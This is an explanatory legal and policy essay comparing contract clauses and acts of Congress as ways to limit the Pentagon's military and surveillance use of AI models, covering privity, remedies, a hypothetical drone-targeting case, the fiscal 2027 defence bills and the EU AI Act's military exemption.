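Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a contract term, so only the companies in the contract chain could complain if the Pentagon broke it. If Congress passed the same ban, the Pentagon would have a duty to the public to obey it, and auditors, inspectors and sometimes judges could act on violations. Contracts and statutes differ in other ways too, and a statute isn't always better.

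| | Contract with a vendor | Act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | Agency officials and company managers | Both houses of Congress and the president |
| Whom it binds | The parties that signed | Everyone the act covers |
| Publicity | Often secret, in whole or in part | Public text, though the government may keep its reading secret |
| Speed | Days to months | Often a year or more |
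| Duration | Until the contract ends or the parties change it | Until Congress repeals it or it expires |
| Rival vendors | Free to accept looser terms | Unable to offer a way around a limit on the agency |
| Who can enforce it | The parties | Depends on the act: superiors, inspectors, auditors, prosecutors, courts |
| What an injured outsider can do | Very little | Sue, if Congress has allowed it and the outsider can prove the injury |

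Contract terms can change much faster than statutory requirements take effect. OpenAI changed its surveillance clause within days of signing. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to any formal legal review. Congress addressed testing of the Pentagon's AI models in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to write its assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have replaced today's models several times by then. The act also counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by fifty specialists might escape assessment.

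A statute applies whichever company's model an agency buys, so the agency can't avoid it by switching vendors. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Statutes also tend to last longer than contracts. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was a two-year prototype deal, while FISA has been in force since 1978.

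### Why an injured outsider usually cannot sue on the contract

A contract traditionally gives rights only to the parties, a rule called privity. Courts make an exception for an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit, but they apply it cautiously to government contracts because almost anyone might benefit from those. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough water, and New York's highest court refused to let the owner sue on the agreement. The court would not assume that the company had meant to accept liability to every resident.

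In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health clinics sued drug makers for charging more than the price limits in their agreements with the federal government. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the agreements only repeated duties from a statute that gave clinics no right to sue. An AI contract that mostly lists existing laws has the same weakness, since outsiders can't use it to enforce laws that give them no right to sue.

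If the Pentagon broke its promise to OpenAI and used a model to profile a nurse in Ohio, she would have a better claim than the warehouse owner, because the clause protects people like her. But people can sue the US government only where Congress permits it, and the main statute on contract claims mostly provides for money. Even if the nurse won, she probably couldn't get an order to stop the profiling. OpenAI and the Pentagon could also defeat her claim with a sentence in their agreement saying that it gives no rights to anyone else, which is a common term in commercial contracts.

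Under a statute, the nurse would still need a provision that let her sue. The Privacy Act has one, which allows damages if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and she proved an actual loss. FISA has one too, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that it does not allow damages claims against the government itself.

She would also have to find out about the profile. From 2006 a secret court interpreted a public statute, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as letting the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Outsiders could do little about it until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer of the phone company named in the order, then sued. In 2015 an appeals court agreed that the programme went beyond the statute, and Congress voted the next month to end it. A leaked contract could also have exposed the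 programme, but it would not have given the ACLU a law to sue under.

### One rule in three forms

In a hypothetical case, a drone unit overseas operates under the rule "no model selects a human target without human approval". The unit uses a model to choose people to strike, and an officer has to approve each name. During a busy week, someone changes a setting so that the software records an approval if nobody objects within thirty seconds. Over two nights, the model selects forty men without anyone looking at their names.

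If the rule is a clause in the vendor's contract, the vendor may never hear about the change. Even a vendor that could read the traffic would see a recorded approval for every name. The unit's commander could restore the human check at once, but the vendor could intervene only if it ran the service or a filter on it.

If the Pentagon breached a contract clause limiting its use of a model for targeting, it would probably owe the vendor very little. Contract damages compensate the vendor for its own loss, and a vendor that has received its full fee has lost almost nothing. A breach that led to forty deaths could therefore result in a symbolic award. The parties could agree in advance on a fixed sum for each breach, but the Pentagon would have little reason to accept that. The two sides could also remove the clause just by signing an amendment, possibly in secret, or the Pentagon could leave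 it in place and use another company's model for targeting.

A Pentagon directive would cover the other company's model too. The rule would have to be new, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force but not approval of each target. Military lawyers, senior commanders and the inspector general would have some reason to look for breaches, and any superior officer could order the unit to fix the setting that night. The person who changed it might face discipline or a court-martial for neglecting a duty. Enforcement would depend largely on the superiors, who may themselves have wanted faster strikes.

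The Pentagon could repeal its directive with a signature. The current directive also lets the deputy secretary waive the review of a new autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason and the expected duration. An earlier act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon can meet both requirements after its decision has taken effect, and neither requirement applies when a unit violates the directive without a waiver.

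Whether a rule is in a contract or a statute, people inside the military unit would be the first to know if it were broken. But Congress can require the military to keep evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With good records, an investigator might notice a suspicious pattern, such as forty approvals that each took exactly thirty seconds.

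Superior officers would still be the only people able to stop the strikes quickly. Congress could cut off funds, but that takes months, and judges are very reluctant to supervise military operations. The penalty for violating a statute would depend on what Congress had written into it. In 2014 the Pentagon exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by statute. The Government Accountability Office concluded that this violated both the notice requirement and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not made available. Wilful violations of the Antideficiency Act are crimes, but no prosecution followed.

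Congress could repeal the rule only by passing another act, which would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. A president who disliked the rule might instead argue that it interfered with the powers of the commander in chief, much as the Obama administration argued about the notice requirement for the Bergdahl exchange. Or the Pentagon's lawyers might decide that thirty seconds of silence counts as approval. Congress could prevent that by defining "approval", as could the drafters of a contract or a directive.

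The families of the forty men would probably have no remedy in an American court under any of the three. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the usual basis for suing the government over a death, excludes claims for injuries in foreign countries and claims arising from combat in wartime. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it held that the decision to strike belonged to the president and Congress. A statute could create a right to compensation, but a ban on unapproved targeting would not do so by itself.

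### The fiscal 2027 defence bills

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and members attach many other policies to it because Congress treats the bill as essential. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy through their versions of the bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This version has the more detailed rules on AI. Autonomous weapons would need to allow human supervision, let people intervene in or end an attack, and have a fail-safe for manual control. The bill would turn the Pentagon's existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of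 autonomous weapons technology.

The bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its central standard, so it would not require a person to approve each target. The thirty-second setting might comply if the Pentagon's lawyers accepted that an officer with a chance to object had exercised enough judgment. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be available.

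Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broader than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, but its reach would depend on the bill's definitions and exceptions. The Arms Control Association considers the bill less specific on domestic surveillance than proposals from other Democratic senators.

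The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. In the drone example, a particular officer would have to answer for the forty strikes. This version lets the Pentagon decide more of the policy's content than the Senate's does.

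Several U.S. senators have introduced separate bills. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from Mark Kelly of Arizona, would set requirements for human judgment, and the committee took substantial parts of its text from Kelly's proposal. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from Adam Schiff of California, would set design and safety requirements. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* shows how hard such bills are to draft. Its text on GovInfo defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A language model that only recommends names to an officer seems to fall outside that definition.

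None of this is law. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but the Senate had not passed its own version. Democrats blocked it on July 14 over the war in Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*), and senators withdrew the motion to take it up nine days later (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A former Republican congressman was still urging Congress to pass the bill on November 17 (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*), and it does not appear to have become law by early December.

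The main obstacles had little to do with AI. They included the war and the House's arrangement to attach its bill to a disputed voter identification measure. Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted the language on autonomous weapons, much of it from a Democratic bill, into their draft. Even a rule with support from both parties can wait months for the bill that contains it to pass, and negotiators may change or drop the rule before the final vote. In late October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still pressing for strong AI provisions in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

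### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act is a general statute on AI, but it leaves out the uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. It does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for lethal force. A European defence ministry that buys a targeting model must therefore rely on national law, the laws of war and its own contract.

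The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a system sold for both military and civilian use falls within the Act. If an intelligence service lends its profiling software to the police, even briefly, the Act applies to the police's use of it.

For civilian agencies, the problem with the EU AI Act is delay. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

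Before the statutory duties begin, a city can use the EU model clauses to put similar duties into its contracts, but a regulator can't yet fine the supplier under the statutory ones.

### Who should set the limits?

One argument for contracts as a stopgap is that developers know their own models well. If a developer finds in testing that its model confuses farm tools with rifles in drone footage, it can forbid using the model to identify weapons in such footage until a later version passes the test. Congress would struggle to write rules that detailed, and they would soon be out of date. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts part of this argument. He writes in Tech Policy Press that limits built into a model can complement the Pentagon's own oversight, because a second safety system can make operations more reliable.

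Castro thinks elected institutions should decide what surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow. ITIF (2026) summarises his view as rejecting both executive pressure and private contract terms as ways to settle such questions. Anthropic is usually the one accused of making policy without a mandate, but the Pentagon was also using contracts to make policy. By demanding "any lawful use" from one vendor after another, officials permitted the analysis of purchased data on Americans without asking Congress whether it should be allowed. Tillipman's criticism applies to both sides, since neither the vendor's limits nor the government's permissions came from a public process.

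The objection that contract terms amount to private lawmaking is stronger against a sole supplier, or a large buyer that imposes the same terms on a whole industry, than against one company among several, whose terms apply only to its own contracts.

Some scholars want governments to use their purchasing power more deliberately. International law already requires many states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that procurement, unlike such a review, can influence the design from the start. A buyer could require targeting software to show the officer the evidence and wait for a decision, however long it takes, which would have ruled out the thirty-second setting. The objection about secrecy is also much weaker if the government publishes such terms in draft and invites comments, as GSA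 did with its AI clause.

Regulating through contracts requires officials who can write good terms and check that vendors meet them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the procurement workforce while the strategy gives officials more power to waive rules. A statute would not remove the problem. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

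Others think existing law is enough. Deliberately killing civilians is a war crime whether a person or a program chose the target, and a commander can't escape responsibility by blaming software. Courts have applied the Fourth Amendment to wiretaps, heat-sensing cameras and phone location records without a new statute for each. General rules like these can outlast a definition of AI that Congress writes in 2026. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could reduce the risk of outdated rules by having them expire after one or two years, though judging by the recent history of the defence bill, renewal could easily fail.

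General law can take a long time to catch up. Police had been obtaining phone location records for years before the Supreme Court restricted the practice in *Carpenter* in 2018. The case reached the Court because prosecutors had used the records openly at a trial, whereas a secret profile on a classified network may never come before a judge. Relying on existing law therefore works better for war crimes, where the rule is already clear, than for purchased data, where it is not.

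### Do contracts and statutes help or displace each other?

A contract could reduce the pressure for a statute if the public believed the vendor had solved the problem. In 2026 the opposite seems to have happened. Senators introduced their bills after the Anthropic dispute drew attention to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Bloomberg Tax reports that the Senate committee was trying to regulate them for the first time.

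Congress often relies on contracts to apply a statute to individual companies. The defence act for fiscal 2019 effectively barred the government from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies, and agencies enforce the ban through clauses that require contractors to disclose whether they use it. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors, by changing its procurement rules or by similar means.

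A new statute would also change what "any lawful use" clauses permit, without any renegotiation. If Congress banned the bulk profiling of Americans from purchased data, the permission in Google's agreement would no longer cover it. The ban would also help with a conflict Tillipman identifies in OpenAI's deal, where it is unclear what happens if the company's filters block something the contract permits. OpenAI could block requests for the banned use without contradicting the contract.

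A weak statute could make stronger contract terms harder to obtain. If the Senate's standard of "appropriate" human judgment became law and a vendor then asked for human approval of every target, the Pentagon could answer that Congress had considered the question and chosen a looser standard. Congress could prevent this by stating that its standard is a minimum and that agencies may agree to stricter terms.
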